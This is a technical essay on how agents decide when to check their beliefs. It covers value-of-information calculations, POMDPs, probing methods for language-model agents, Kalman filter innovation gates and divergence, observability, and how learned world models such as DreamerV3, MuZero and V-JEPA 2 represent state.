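Treating the estimate as true also fails when the agent has to choose whether to sense. The standard linear problem doesn't include this choice, because readings arrive on a fixed schedule. If each reading uses up some resource, such as time or energy, an agent that treats its estimate as true will never take one, because it expects to learn nothing. Even in the linear case, where the steering rule still holds, deciding when to measure is a separate problem.

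A related difficulty arises when the agent doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the world. Suppose a robot is pushing a load of unknown weight, and a push of size $u$ moves it by $bu$. The robot knows the distance to the target, $x$, but for $b$ it has only an estimate $\hat{b}$ with variance $s^2$. If effort is free, the expected cost is

$$(x-\hat{b}u)^2 + s^2u^2.$$

This time the uncertainty is multiplied by the size of the push, so it affects the decision. The best single push is $\hat{b}x/(\hat{b}^2+s^2)$, which is smaller than the certainty-equivalent push, $x/\hat{b}$. With $\hat{b}$ and $s^2$ both equal to 1, it is half as large. But if the robot has more pushes to come, it would learn little about the load from a tiny push, so a somewhat larger one may improve its later pushes. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control* around 1960, because the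 same action both steers the system and gathers information about it.

### Working out what a look is worth

The remaining answer is to check when doing so raises expected utility. Suppose an agent's belief has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Acting on a correct belief gains 10 units of utility, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and a stopped action gains nothing. A check subtracts 1 unit, catches 90 percent of wrong beliefs, and wrongly stops 5 percent of sound actions.

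If the agent acts without checking, its expected result is

$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02L = 9.8 - 0.02L.$$

If it checks first, it pays 1, completes 95 percent of the sound actions, and still makes 10 percent of the mistakes. Its expected result is

$$-1 + 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 0.1 \times L = 8.31 - 0.002L.$$

| Cost of acting on a wrong belief | Act without checking | Check first |
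|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.40 | 8.27 |
| 83 | 8.14 | 8.14 |
| 200 | 5.80 | 7.91 |

The check costs 1.49 in total, including 0.49 from the sound actions it stops. It saves $0.018L$, so the two policies break even when $L$ is about 83. The belief is equally reliable in every row, and only the cost of a mistake changes which policy is better.

Wrong beliefs are rare, so most of the check's alarms are false. When it stops an action, there is still a 73 percent chance that the belief was right. If $L$ is 20, the agent should act anyway, because the expected result is about 1.9, compared with 0 for stopping. The check is then useless even before subtracting 1 for running it, because no result should change what the agent does. It becomes useful when $L$ passes about 27, and its benefit exceeds that 1 when $L$ passes about 83.

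Decision theorists call this quantity the *value of information*, which is the expected result of the best decision after seeing the evidence minus the expected result of the best decision without it. When $L$ is 200, this check has a value of 3.11, so it is worth making at any cost up to that amount. Before subtracting its cost, evidence that an agent uses properly never has a negative value, but its value is often zero.

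The agent can also do nothing, which is better than acting without a check once $L$ is above 490. Checking first remains worthwhile until $L$ reaches about 4,155. Above that, the few wrong beliefs that the check misses outweigh everything the agent could gain. An agent about to overwrite the only copy of someone's work is probably in this range. It needs a better check or a way to reduce $L$, and reducing $L$ by making a backup first is often easier.

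### Looking as one action among others

The example allows the agent one look, but an agent can often look again. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a framework that covers repeated looks. Its standard introduction for AI researchers is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's "Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains" (1998). A POMDP specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a probability for every state and updates them all after each action and observation.

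The framework treats a probe like any other action and has no separate rule for checking. A probe is justified by the better decisions it leads to later.

In an example from the 1998 paper, an agent stands before two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After the agent has listened once, opening the door that seems safe still has an expected reward of −6.5. If it listens again and hears the same thing, it can be 97 percent sure, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. How many times the agent should listen depends on what it hears, so a fixed rule such as "check once" would be wrong here.

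This calculation assumes that the two sounds are independent evidence. It would not work for the faulty file searches in coding agents, which returned the same wrong answer every time.

A complete solution to a POMDP gives the best action for every belief the agent could have. Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that computing one is usually impractical, and also unnecessary because an agent will only ever reach a tiny fraction of those beliefs. Their agent instead makes a partial plan, acts on it, and plans again if an observation differs from what the plan assumed.

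### A planner that can represent "unknown"

Instead of assigning each fact a probability, BKLVA marks it as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. For example, a robot clearing out a closed drawer has to know whether the drawer is empty, which is unknown at the start. Looking inside has the precondition that the answer is unknown, so the planner cannot include a check of a fact it already counts as known.

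An ordinary planner assumes that each action has a definite result, but looking in a drawer could show that it is empty or that it contains something. BKLVA handles this by splitting the look into two imaginary actions, one for each result, and letting the planner use whichever is more convenient. The planner might plan to open the drawer, find it empty and finish. If the drawer turns out to contain a block, the robot updates its belief and makes a new plan to remove the block. Planning for the convenient result is safe here because the robot looks before relying on it.

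The observations come from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The system sends it camera images with questions such as whether a drawer is empty, and the model can report that the answer is unknown. For earlier planners of this kind, engineers had to build a separate detector for each fact.

Zhao and colleagues tested BKLVA on three simulated tasks that used real photographs, with ten runs of each. In the first, the robot had to move cups into a box, and everything was visible from the start. In the second, it had to empty a drawer. In the third, it had to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which took at least 14 steps. BKLVA succeeded in 100, 80 and 70 percent of runs, in that order. A vision-language model that chose the actions directly succeeded in 30, 0 and 0 percent. A system that turned the images into captions and passed them to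 a language model for planning scored 100, 10 and 0 percent, and one that passed on true-or-false labels instead scored 90, 0 and 0.

The cup task shows that an agent without a clear record of what it knows can look too much as well as too little. The robot had nothing to find out, but looking actions were still available. BKLVA took the shortest route every time. The caption-based system also succeeded every time, but scored 0.49 out of 1 for efficiency, and Zhao and colleagues report that all the alternatives tended to take unnecessary steps.

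These results don't show how much the "unknown" value contributed, because BKLVA also planned with a conventional planning program, while two of the alternatives planned with a language model. Ten runs per task is a small sample, and all the systems used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best. Zhao and colleagues also ran BKLVA on a Spot robot, which inspected three cups and removed the empty ones, but they didn't compare it with other systems in that demonstration.

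BKLVA has two gaps that matter for checking. First, a known fact never becomes unknown again. A new observation or one of the robot's own actions can change it from true to false or back, but the passage of time has no effect. If the robot has found a drawer empty and a person later puts something in it, the robot will go on treating the drawer as empty. Second, BKLVA marks each fact only as true, false or unknown, with no degrees of confidence, so the planner cannot weigh a 2 percent chance of error against the size of the loss. It looks when the goal depends on an unknown fact, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

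### Spending a limited number of probes

*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) presents EnvProbe, a method for language-model agents that keep a list of beliefs, such as which tools are available or which doors are locked. The agent can't check every belief. It has a fixed number of probes, and each one reveals the true value of one belief but takes a step that the agent could have used for its task.

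Before each action, EnvProbe gives every belief four scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

- How important the belief is to the whole task.
- How directly the proposed action depends on it.
- How long ago the agent last verified it, with the maximum reached after ten steps.
- How uncertain the agent reports being about it.

If the belief with the highest total is above a threshold and budget remains, the agent probes that belief, corrects it and plans again. Otherwise it goes ahead with the action.

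Song and Cai tested this in three small artificial environments with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive 2024 model. In the environment with interdependent tools, 43.1 percent of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when it used EnvProbe, compared with 31.3 percent when it probed at regular intervals. The gap was much smaller in the two spatial environments, which had moving objects and changing routes, where EnvProbe reached 34.1 percent and regular probing reached 30.3 percent.

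Song and Cai also claim that EnvProbe is substantially more accurate than agents that don't probe, but their published figures don't support this well. Their only score for an agent that doesn't probe is 38.7 percent in the spatial environments, which is higher than EnvProbe's. Scores from different rows may not be comparable, since an agent that probed according to its own uncertainty has a spatial score of 35.2 percent in one row and 30.3 percent in another. The results are reasonable evidence that choosing probes carefully works better than probing on a timer, but not that probing works better than not probing.

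The most useful results come from removing one score at a time in the tool environment. Without the importance score, accuracy fell from 43.1 to 27.1 percent, and without the dependence score it fell to 31.0 percent. Removing the score for time since the last check made little difference, and removing the agent's reported uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8 percent. The structure of the task was therefore a good guide to which beliefs were wrong, unlike the agent's reported uncertainty. This favours starting from the action's preconditions when choosing what to check.

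Without the uncertainty score, the agent had more correct beliefs at the end but completed only 8.2 percent of its tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for the full method. Song and Cai attribute this to the trade-off between correcting beliefs and completing the task. An agent can use so many steps learning about its surroundings that it has too few left to act.

EnvProbe's formula also differs from the value of information because it adds its scores, whereas the expected loss from a wrong belief is the probability of error multiplied by the loss the error would cause. A belief that the agent verified a moment ago, with full confidence, can still score 2 out of 4 because it is important and the next action depends on it. The agent would probably learn nothing from probing it again. Multiplying would avoid this problem, but it would need a trustworthy probability of error, which these agents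 did not supply.

A worse problem is that an agent relying only on its reported uncertainty never probes the wrong beliefs it holds confidently. If it is highly confident in six out of ten wrong beliefs, it can find at most four of them. Overconfidence would also distort the calculation of whether a check is worthwhile. When a mistake carries a penalty of 200, the check in that example is worthwhile if the belief has more than about a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong. An agent that put the chance at 0.5 percent when it was really 2 percent would wrongly skip the check. Where possible, the designer should estimate this chance from a record of how often similar beliefs have turned out wrong, instead of asking the agent how sure it is.

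## Testing an explicit state estimate against measurements

The language-model agents that tested EnvProbe could not give a trustworthy probability that a belief was wrong. A state estimate can include one because its designer has specified the usual size of the errors in the machine's motion and sensor. The agent uses those numbers to calculate how far a reading should fall from the predicted value. If a reading falls much further away, something is probably wrong with the estimate, the sensor or the designer's numbers.

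### The Bayes filter

The general method is the *Bayes filter*, the rule that the agent in the tiger example used to update its probabilities. It has two steps. Imagine a cart on a straight track that a designer has divided into short cells. The cart's computer holds a probability $b(x)$ for each cell $x$. When the cart receives a command $u$, the computer predicts where it will end up:

$$\bar{b}(x') = \sum_x p(x' \mid x, u)\, b(x)$$

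Here $p(x' \mid x, u)$ is the probability that the command takes the cart from cell $x$ to cell $x'$. This step usually spreads the probability over more cells, because the wheels may slip. A sensor then returns a reading $z$, and the computer corrects the prediction:

$$b(x') = \frac{p(z \mid x')\, \bar{b}(x')}{\sum_{y} p(z \mid y)\, \bar{b}(y)}$$

The term $p(z \mid x')$ is the probability of getting this reading if the cart is in cell $x'$, so the reading raises the probability of cells that explain it well.

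The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability of this reading under the prediction made before it arrived, so a very small value means the reading was unexpected.

The method assumes that the next state depends only on the present state, the command and chance. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), a NASA handbook on spacecraft navigation, calls this the Markov property. A cart with a slowly leaking tyre would violate the assumption unless the state included tyre pressure.

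### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Keeping a probability for every cell becomes impractical when the state has many variables. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, replaces these probabilities with a best estimate and a variance. This loses no information if the system is linear and the errors are Gaussian. Certainty equivalence also works under these conditions.

Suppose the cart's estimated position is $\hat{x} = 2.00$ metres, with variance $P = 0.0064$. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 8 centimetres. The computer tells the cart to move $u = 0.50$ metres. Each move adds an error with variance $Q = 0.0036$, or a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. The prediction is

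$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + u = 2.50, \qquad P^- = P + Q = 0.01.$$

The minus sign marks a value calculated before the reading. The variances add because the two errors are independent.

The cart also has a range sensor whose error has variance $R = 0.0025$, or a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The *innovation* $\nu$ is the difference between the reading and its predicted value, and $S$ is the variance it should have:

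$$\nu = z - \hat{x}^-, \qquad S = P^- + R = 0.0125.$$

$S$ includes the sensor's error as well as the prediction's, since either could cause a difference. The *gain* $K$ is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{S} = 0.8, \qquad \hat{x}^+ = \hat{x}^- + K\nu, \qquad P^+ = (1-K)P^- = 0.002.$$

If the sensor returns 2.62 metres, the innovation is 0.12 metres and the new estimate is 2.596 metres. Its standard deviation is about 4.5 centimetres, which is smaller than the prediction's 10 or the sensor's 5.

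The formula for $P^+$ doesn't include the reading $z$. Carpenter and D'Souza note that engineers can therefore calculate all the variances and gains in advance and store them in a table. The filter would give the same 4.5 centimetres whether the reading was 2.90 metres or 29 metres. Its variance follows from the designer's numbers and doesn't measure how well the filter is doing, so the readings need a separate test.

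### The innovation gate

The usual test divides the square of the innovation by its variance. If the designer's assumptions are right, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and is at most 3.84 in 95 percent of cases. A *gate* accepts a reading if its result is within that limit and rejects it otherwise. For the cart, the gate accepts readings from 2.28 to 2.72 metres.

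| | Reading of 2.62 m | Reading of 2.90 m |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.12 m | 0.40 m |
| Squared innovation divided by its variance | 1.15 | 12.8 |
| Gate | Passes | Fails |
| Estimate afterwards | 2.596 m | 2.50 m |
| Stated standard deviation afterwards | 4.5 cm | 10 cm |

When a reading fails, the filter skips the correction and keeps its prediction. Without the gate, the reading of 2.90 would have moved the estimate to 2.82 metres.

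Drones run this test in flight. *EKF2 Estimation System*, a page from the manual for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes a logged ratio for each sensor. The autopilot rejects a sensor's data when the ratio exceeds 1, and values below 0.3 are typical with good sensors. Dividing the cart's results by 3.84 puts them on a similar scale, at 0.3 and 3.3.

### What a failed gate shows

If all the designer's assumptions were true, a result of 12.8 or more would occur about once in 2,900 readings. This is strong evidence that at least one assumption was false, but it doesn't identify which. The sensor may have picked up an echo from a passing person, or someone may have pushed the cart. The original estimate of 2.00 metres may have been wrong, or the floor may be more slippery than the designer assumed. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that in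 fast-moving systems, delay can also make a filter reject an otherwise accurate measurement. Deciding whether to believe the sensor or the prediction takes further evidence.

A failure just above the limit is much weaker evidence, because the gate rejects one good reading in 20 by design. A cart that took ten readings a second would reject a good one every two seconds on average.

Carpenter and D'Souza say that a purely linear filter doesn't need a gate. If every error is Gaussian and has the stated variance, an unusually large innovation still carries information, and the gain already weights it correctly. They consider a gate essential for the *extended Kalman filter*, which approximates curved relationships as straight lines near the current estimate. A large innovation can push the estimate beyond the region where that approximation is accurate. But a cart with a linear filter would still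 benefit from a gate if people walk in front of its sensor, because their echoes are not part of the Gaussian error.

Passing the gate doesn't show that the prediction was right either. If the cart were at 2.65 metres, 15 centimetres from its predicted position, the reading would still pass about nine times in ten. This does little harm here because the filter then uses the reading to correct its estimate, which reduces the error to about 3 centimetres on average. An agent that treated the pass as confirmation and kept its old estimate would still be 15 centimetres off.

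### The cost of not looking

Without readings, each move adds another 0.0036 to the variance. After $n$ moves, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.0064 + 0.0036n}.$$

| Moves without a reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm |
| 5 | 16 cm |
| 10 | 21 cm |
| 20 | 28 cm |

If the cart takes a reading after every move, its standard deviation settles at about 4 centimetres and stays there.

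Whether 28 centimetres matters depends on the next action. Suppose the cart must be within 30 centimetres of the right place to tip its load into a bin. The chance that it is outside that range is about 0.3 percent after one move and 28 percent after 20. The designer can use the formula to decide when the cart should take a reading. If the standard deviation must not exceed 15 centimetres, the cart can make at most four moves between readings, even if it starts from the original 8 centimetres.

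Skipping readings also makes it harder for the agent to notice a faulty sensor, because the gate widens. After 20 moves without a reading, the gate accepts readings up to 56 centimetres from the prediction. A reading that is 40 centimetres off, which failed after one move, now passes, and the filter moves its estimate almost all the way to it.

This growth is slow because independent errors partly cancel. If a worn wheel made every move 3 centimetres short, the errors would add up to 60 centimetres after 20 moves, but the filter's error estimate would still be 28 centimetres.

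### Variables that readings cannot check

A filter can sometimes check a variable that no sensor measures directly. If the cart's state also included its speed, two position readings a second apart would reveal an error in that speed. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes a filter that also uses GPS position readings to correct its estimates of a drone's velocity, its angles and the constant error in its gyroscopes. The filter can do this because it tracks how errors in different variables are correlated.

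A system is *observable* if its readings over time, together with its known commands, are enough to work out every variable in the state. For a linear system whose rules don't change, there is a simple test. Let $H$ be the row of numbers that says how the reading depends on the state, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix that says how the state changes in one time step. With position and speed as the two variables and a time step of one second,

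$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The engineer puts $H$ above $H\Phi$ and checks whether the two rows carry different information:

$$\text{position sensor: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{speed sensor: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a position sensor, the rows of the observability matrix differ and the system is observable. With only a speed sensor, the second row repeats the first and the position column contains only zeros, so speed readings can't reveal that the cart started in the wrong place, however many are taken. An incremental encoder has the same limitation, so machines that use one have to find a known reference position (home).

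Errors in two variables can also cancel out in the predicted reading, so the test misses them. Suppose the range sensor is mounted so that every reading is 10 centimetres too high. Each reading then depends on the sum of the position and this offset, and no series of readings from that sensor can separate them. If the designer doesn't know about the offset, the filter adds it to the position estimate within a few readings. Its predictions then agree with the readings because both are 10 centimetres too high, and the filter passes its own test with a calculated standard deviation of 4 centimetres. Only evidence that doesn't share the offset, such as a switch at a known point on the track, would expose the error.

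Engineers should therefore check observability before relying on any innovation test. This is harder for nonlinear systems, since Carpenter and D'Souza report that there is no known way to establish their observability for all starting conditions. They also note that observability depends on how the designer represents the problem, so choosing different variables can make an observable system unobservable.

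### Filter divergence

A filter *diverges* when its estimate drifts away from the true state while its stated variance stays small. The gate can make this worse, because a small stated variance makes it reject the readings that would correct the estimate.

Suppose the cart's designer assumes that the wheels never slip and sets $Q$ to zero, but the cart actually travels 47 centimetres on each command to move 50. Suppose also that every sensor reading is exact, so the sensor adds no error, although the filter still uses the sensor variance of 0.0025.

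| Move | Reading falls short of prediction by | Gate accepts differences up to | Stated standard deviation of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | 18.5 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 4 | 6.7 cm | 11.2 cm | 2.7 cm |
| 6 | 9.7 cm | 10.7 cm | 2.2 cm |
| 7 | 11.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 20 | 50.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.0 cm |

Each accepted reading lowers the stated variance, so the filter gives the next reading less weight. The errors build up until the gate rejects a perfect reading on the seventh move. From then on, the filter rejects every reading and falls another 3 centimetres behind with each move. With the original motion variance of 0.0036, the same worn wheel would have left the estimate only about 1.4 centimetres off after each reading.

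A more accurate sensor can contribute to this problem. In the early 1970s, engineers preparing for Space Shuttle flights found that very precise readings combined with a large initial error could make the extended Kalman filter overconfident. The filter's straight-line approximation was poor that far from the true state, but its variance formula treated the correction as nearly perfect. According to Carpenter and D'Souza, the filter then began to ignore new readings even when they differed considerably from its predictions. The engineers addressed this with *underweighting*, which deliberately weakens the correction so that the stated variance falls more slowly. Both the Shuttle and the Artemis I mission flew with it.

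If a filter has already started rejecting good readings, operators can raise its variance again without changing its estimate. NASA's short bulletin *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends including a command for this. For the cart, returning the variance to 0.0064 after the seventh move would widen the gate to 18.5 centimetres. The eighth reading, which is 14 centimetres off, would then pass and pull the estimate back. The same reset would be too late after 20 moves, because the next reading would be more than 50 centimetres off. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore advise it only when operators have reason to believe the estimate itself is still sound.

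An automatic alternative is to limit how long the filter can reject a sensor. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a reset to the GPS position and velocity when a GPS fault has lasted long enough, usually about seven seconds. The reset ends the divergence if the GPS was right all along, but moves the estimate to a false position if the GPS is still faulty.

### What a run of innovations reveals

The readings showed evidence of the worn wheel before the gate rejected any of them. Every reading fell short of its prediction, and six innovations in a row share the same sign by chance only 1 time in 32. A gate misses patterns like this because it checks each reading separately.

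If the model and noise levels are right, the innovations average zero and each one is unrelated to the last. For a sensor that returns a single number, their squares divided by $S$ average 1. An engineer can check all of this while the machine is working. Piché (2016), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, notes that the test on squared innovations does not require knowing the true state. He also shows that the test is equivalent to a Bayesian test of how improbable the readings were under the filter's predictions, the surprise measured by the Bayes filter's denominator.

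Suppose the cart's sensor has become twice as noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres instead of 5, but the filter still uses the old figure. If the filter used every reading, nearly four in five would fall within the gate, but the normalised squares would average about 2.5. With a correct filter, the average over 50 readings falls between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95 percent of runs, so an average near 2.5 would be clear evidence of a problem.

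The average doesn't show which noise level is wrong, because $S$ includes both motion and sensor error, but the order of the innovations can help. A filter that gives its sensor too much weight follows each random error and then has to correct for it, so its innovations tend to alternate in sign. If it gives the sensor too little weight, it lags behind the true state, and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. An average innovation that stays away from zero suggests a consistent error in the motion model, such as the worn wheel.

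The length of the run is a compromise, because an average over many readings can detect a small fault but responds slowly to a sudden one. MITRE's patent *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025) uses several monitors, each of which sums the test statistic over a different period and has its own threshold, so the designer doesn't have to choose a single length.

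Some sensors have errors that are correlated from one reading to the next. For example, a GPS receiver may already contain a Kalman filter, whose output carries errors forward in time. A second filter that treats ten such readings as independent evidence will understate the variance of its estimate, even if the manufacturer's stated accuracy is correct. Carpenter and D'Souza warn in their handbook that engineers often dismiss this problem as academic, although it greatly increases the risk to the navigation system.

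Engineers also have to be careful about which innovations they average, because the gate removes the largest ones and makes the accepted readings look better than they should. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. For a sensor that returns two numbers, the normalised squares should average 2, but after a 95 percent gate they average only 1.685. For a sensor that returns one number, like the cart's, the paper's formula gives 0.76 instead of 1. An engineer who didn't know this would conclude that the filter's variances were too large and reduce them. The gate would then become narrower and reject more good readings.

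To simulate this, Or ran a tracking problem 1,200 times, starting the filter with the correct noise levels. A tuning rule that used accepted readings and aimed for an average of 2 settled on a sensor variance about 20 percent too low. With Or's corrected target, the estimate was within about 4 percent of the true value. The corrected rule also had a smaller average position error, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the evidence for that benefit is weaker. The filter with no gate was the most accurate, as expected in a simulation with no faulty readings to reject.

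The effect is much stronger when a tracker receives several possible readings and uses the one closest to its prediction, because that choice makes the prediction look accurate whatever its quality. In Or's simulation, the average fell to 0.91 with two readings inside the gate and to 0.19 with ten.

### What the designer has to supply

All of these tests depend on choices the designer made before the cart moved, including which variables to estimate. For the cart, the only variable is its position along the track. PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, uses a longer list that includes orientation, velocity, position and gyroscope bias. Neither list includes a person standing in the way, so the filter can register that person only indirectly, as an innovation that its variables don't account for.

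The designer also wrote the motion model, in which a command to move 0.50 metres adds 0.50 to the position, and the sensor model, in which the reading equals the position plus random error. Finally, the designer set the starting variance and the noise levels. These are the hardest numbers to get right because they describe errors, which depend on the floor, the load and the age of the wheels. The designer can use recorded innovations to improve them, but only for conditions like those in the recording.

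A software agent can use the same structure with simpler numbers. If it moves 12 files into an empty folder and a listing then shows only one, the innovation is −11. The gate needs no tolerance here, because any difference means the prediction or the listing is wrong. But someone still has to decide to predict the number of files in that folder.

This work gives the designer an estimate that people can check. The cart's position is a number in metres, so a technician who doubts the figure of 2.596 can measure the distance with a tape.

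## How a learned world model differs from an explicit state estimate

An explicit state estimate works when somebody can write down how each reading depends on the state. For a camera, this is usually infeasible. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and no engineer could write a formula for how they all depend on the position of a cup, the folds in a towel and the light from a window.

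A *world model* learns the relationship instead. Engineers record observations and actions, then train a neural network to predict what follows each action. The network summarises what it has received so far in a *latent state*, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. The numbers have no labels or units, and training determines what they stand for. An agent with a world model can still predict, observe and correct, as a Kalman filter does, but it is much harder to tell whether the corrected belief is right.

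### Memory, prior and posterior

The agent PlaNet learned to control simulated robots from camera images using a *recurrent state-space model*. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) compares this design to a non-linear Kalman filter. PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, kept the design. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. The paper appeared in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

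At each time step $t$, DreamerV3 does the following:

1. It updates its memory, $h_t$, from the previous memory, the previous latent variables $z_{t-1}$ and the action it has just taken, $a_{t-1}$.
2. From the memory alone, it calculates a *prior*, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, which gives a probability to each possible value of the new latent variables before the camera image arrives.
3. When the image $x_t$ arrives, a network called the encoder combines it with the memory to produce a *posterior*, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
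4. It draws a value of $z_t$ at random from the posterior. This value and the memory together make up the latent state, which the agent uses to choose its next action.

The prior corresponds to the Kalman filter's prediction, and the posterior to its corrected estimate.

PlaNet's world model has a memory that keeps track of things out of view. In one of its tasks, the camera was fixed and a cart could roll out of the picture. The model also has a random part, which lets it represent several possible outcomes of the same action. PlaNet needed both parts to plan well. According to Hafner and colleagues, a model without randomness can follow only one future, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A model with only randomness has trouble remembering anything for more than a few steps.

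A Kalman filter uses the stated size of the sensor's errors to calculate how far to correct its estimate. DreamerV3's encoder has no such figure. It produces the posterior directly, and nothing guarantees that it weights the image and the memory correctly. DreamerV3 also passes only the value it draws from the posterior into its memory. If the encoder gives one value a probability of 85 percent and the model draws that value, the other 15 percent has no effect on later steps.

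### The training loss

Training adjusts the networks to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures their errors. DreamerV3's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, is high if the model cannot reconstruct the camera image from the latent state, or cannot predict the reward and whether the task continues. Minimizing it pushes the latent state to retain information about the image.

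The other two parts use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the posterior $q$ is from the prior $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the prior and posterior are the same, and large when the posterior makes something likely that the prior made unlikely. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The dynamics loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$, reduces the divergence by changing the prior, so the model learns to predict better. The representation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, reduces it by changing the posterior, so the encoder learns to keep information that is easy to predict. The representation loss is risky because an encoder that ignored the camera would be perfectly predictable. DreamerV3 limits this risk by giving the representation loss a weight of 0.1 and ignoring any divergence below 1 nat. Below that level, training concentrates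 on the prediction loss.

### Real steps and imagined steps

A world model can also run without observations. In an *imagined rollout*, it skips the encoder, draws $z_t$ from the prior and feeds that sample into its memory at each step. DreamerV3 predicted 45 frames of a maze or a walking robot from the five preceding images and a list of actions. It uses shorter rollouts, with a horizon of 16 steps, to train the network that chooses its actions.

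Rollouts accumulate errors in the same way as dead reckoning, because no observations correct the imagined steps. But at each real observation, the encoder produces a new posterior, and the agent chooses its next action from this corrected latent state. PlaNet also makes a new plan each time. It repeats each chosen action a few times before it takes another observation, so it acts without correction during those short gaps.

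A new image corrects the latent state but doesn't change the policy the agent has learned. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a glass pushed off a table lands intact. An agent trained on those rollouts may learn to push glasses off tables, and will do so even when its latent state correctly represents where the glass is. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pre-VLA* that poor actions can also make a rollout show a success that would not happen, and they use a verifier to filter out such actions before they reach the model.

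More recent models produce better rollouts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that processes a fixed number of recent frames. To test it, they had a person play the video game Minecraft inside its predictions. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model they tested. The predicted world stayed consistent only within the model's context of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else, which would not happen in a program that kept the inventory as a list. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) trains a model of human movement on both observed and imagined steps, which is meant to make it robust to missing observations.

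### Models that do not reconstruct what they observe

DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images, so an engineer can at least decode its latent state into a picture and look at it. Other world models are trained without reconstructing images.

MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict only the reward, the value (the expected total future reward) and the move that a search would choose. The training loss does not require its hidden state to match the board. Even so, at Go it slightly outperformed AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. Its model also remained reliable in searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

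*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains this difference through *value equivalence*. A model can be wrong about what the agent will observe and still be right about the value of the policies it has to compare. If a red door and a blue door lead to equal rewards, the model can treat them as the same door. This makes the model simpler, but the agent can't use it to tell the doors apart if it is later asked to avoid the red one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports a related weakness, that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not seen in training. MuZero's search avoids much of this problem because it favours familiar moves, for which the model is more accurate.

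MuZero computes its hidden state afresh from past observations before each search, so errors in one search don't carry over to the next. But its belief is hard to test. MuZero predicts no image to compare with the real one, and in a board game the only reward arrives at the end. A mismatch between the predicted hidden state and the one computed from the next observation doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because MuZero's training never required the two to match. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, added a loss that trains them to match.

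V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, predicts features of video instead of pixels. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of parts hidden from it. The aim is to keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore details such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves.

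The user gives the model a picture of the desired result, and the model searches for the movement whose predicted features are closest to the picture's. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. On two arms in laboratories that were not in the training data, the system picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent. Another system, Octo, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent. Each figure is an average from only ten trials in each laboratory, but the gap is large.

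V-JEPA 2 represents each frame as a grid of features containing 360,448 numbers. It predicts a single grid without a probability. An engineer can measure the distance between the predicted and observed features, but the model doesn't provide an expected size for that distance, whereas a Kalman filter computes one for its innovation. The engineer would have to collect distances from successful runs to learn what is normal.

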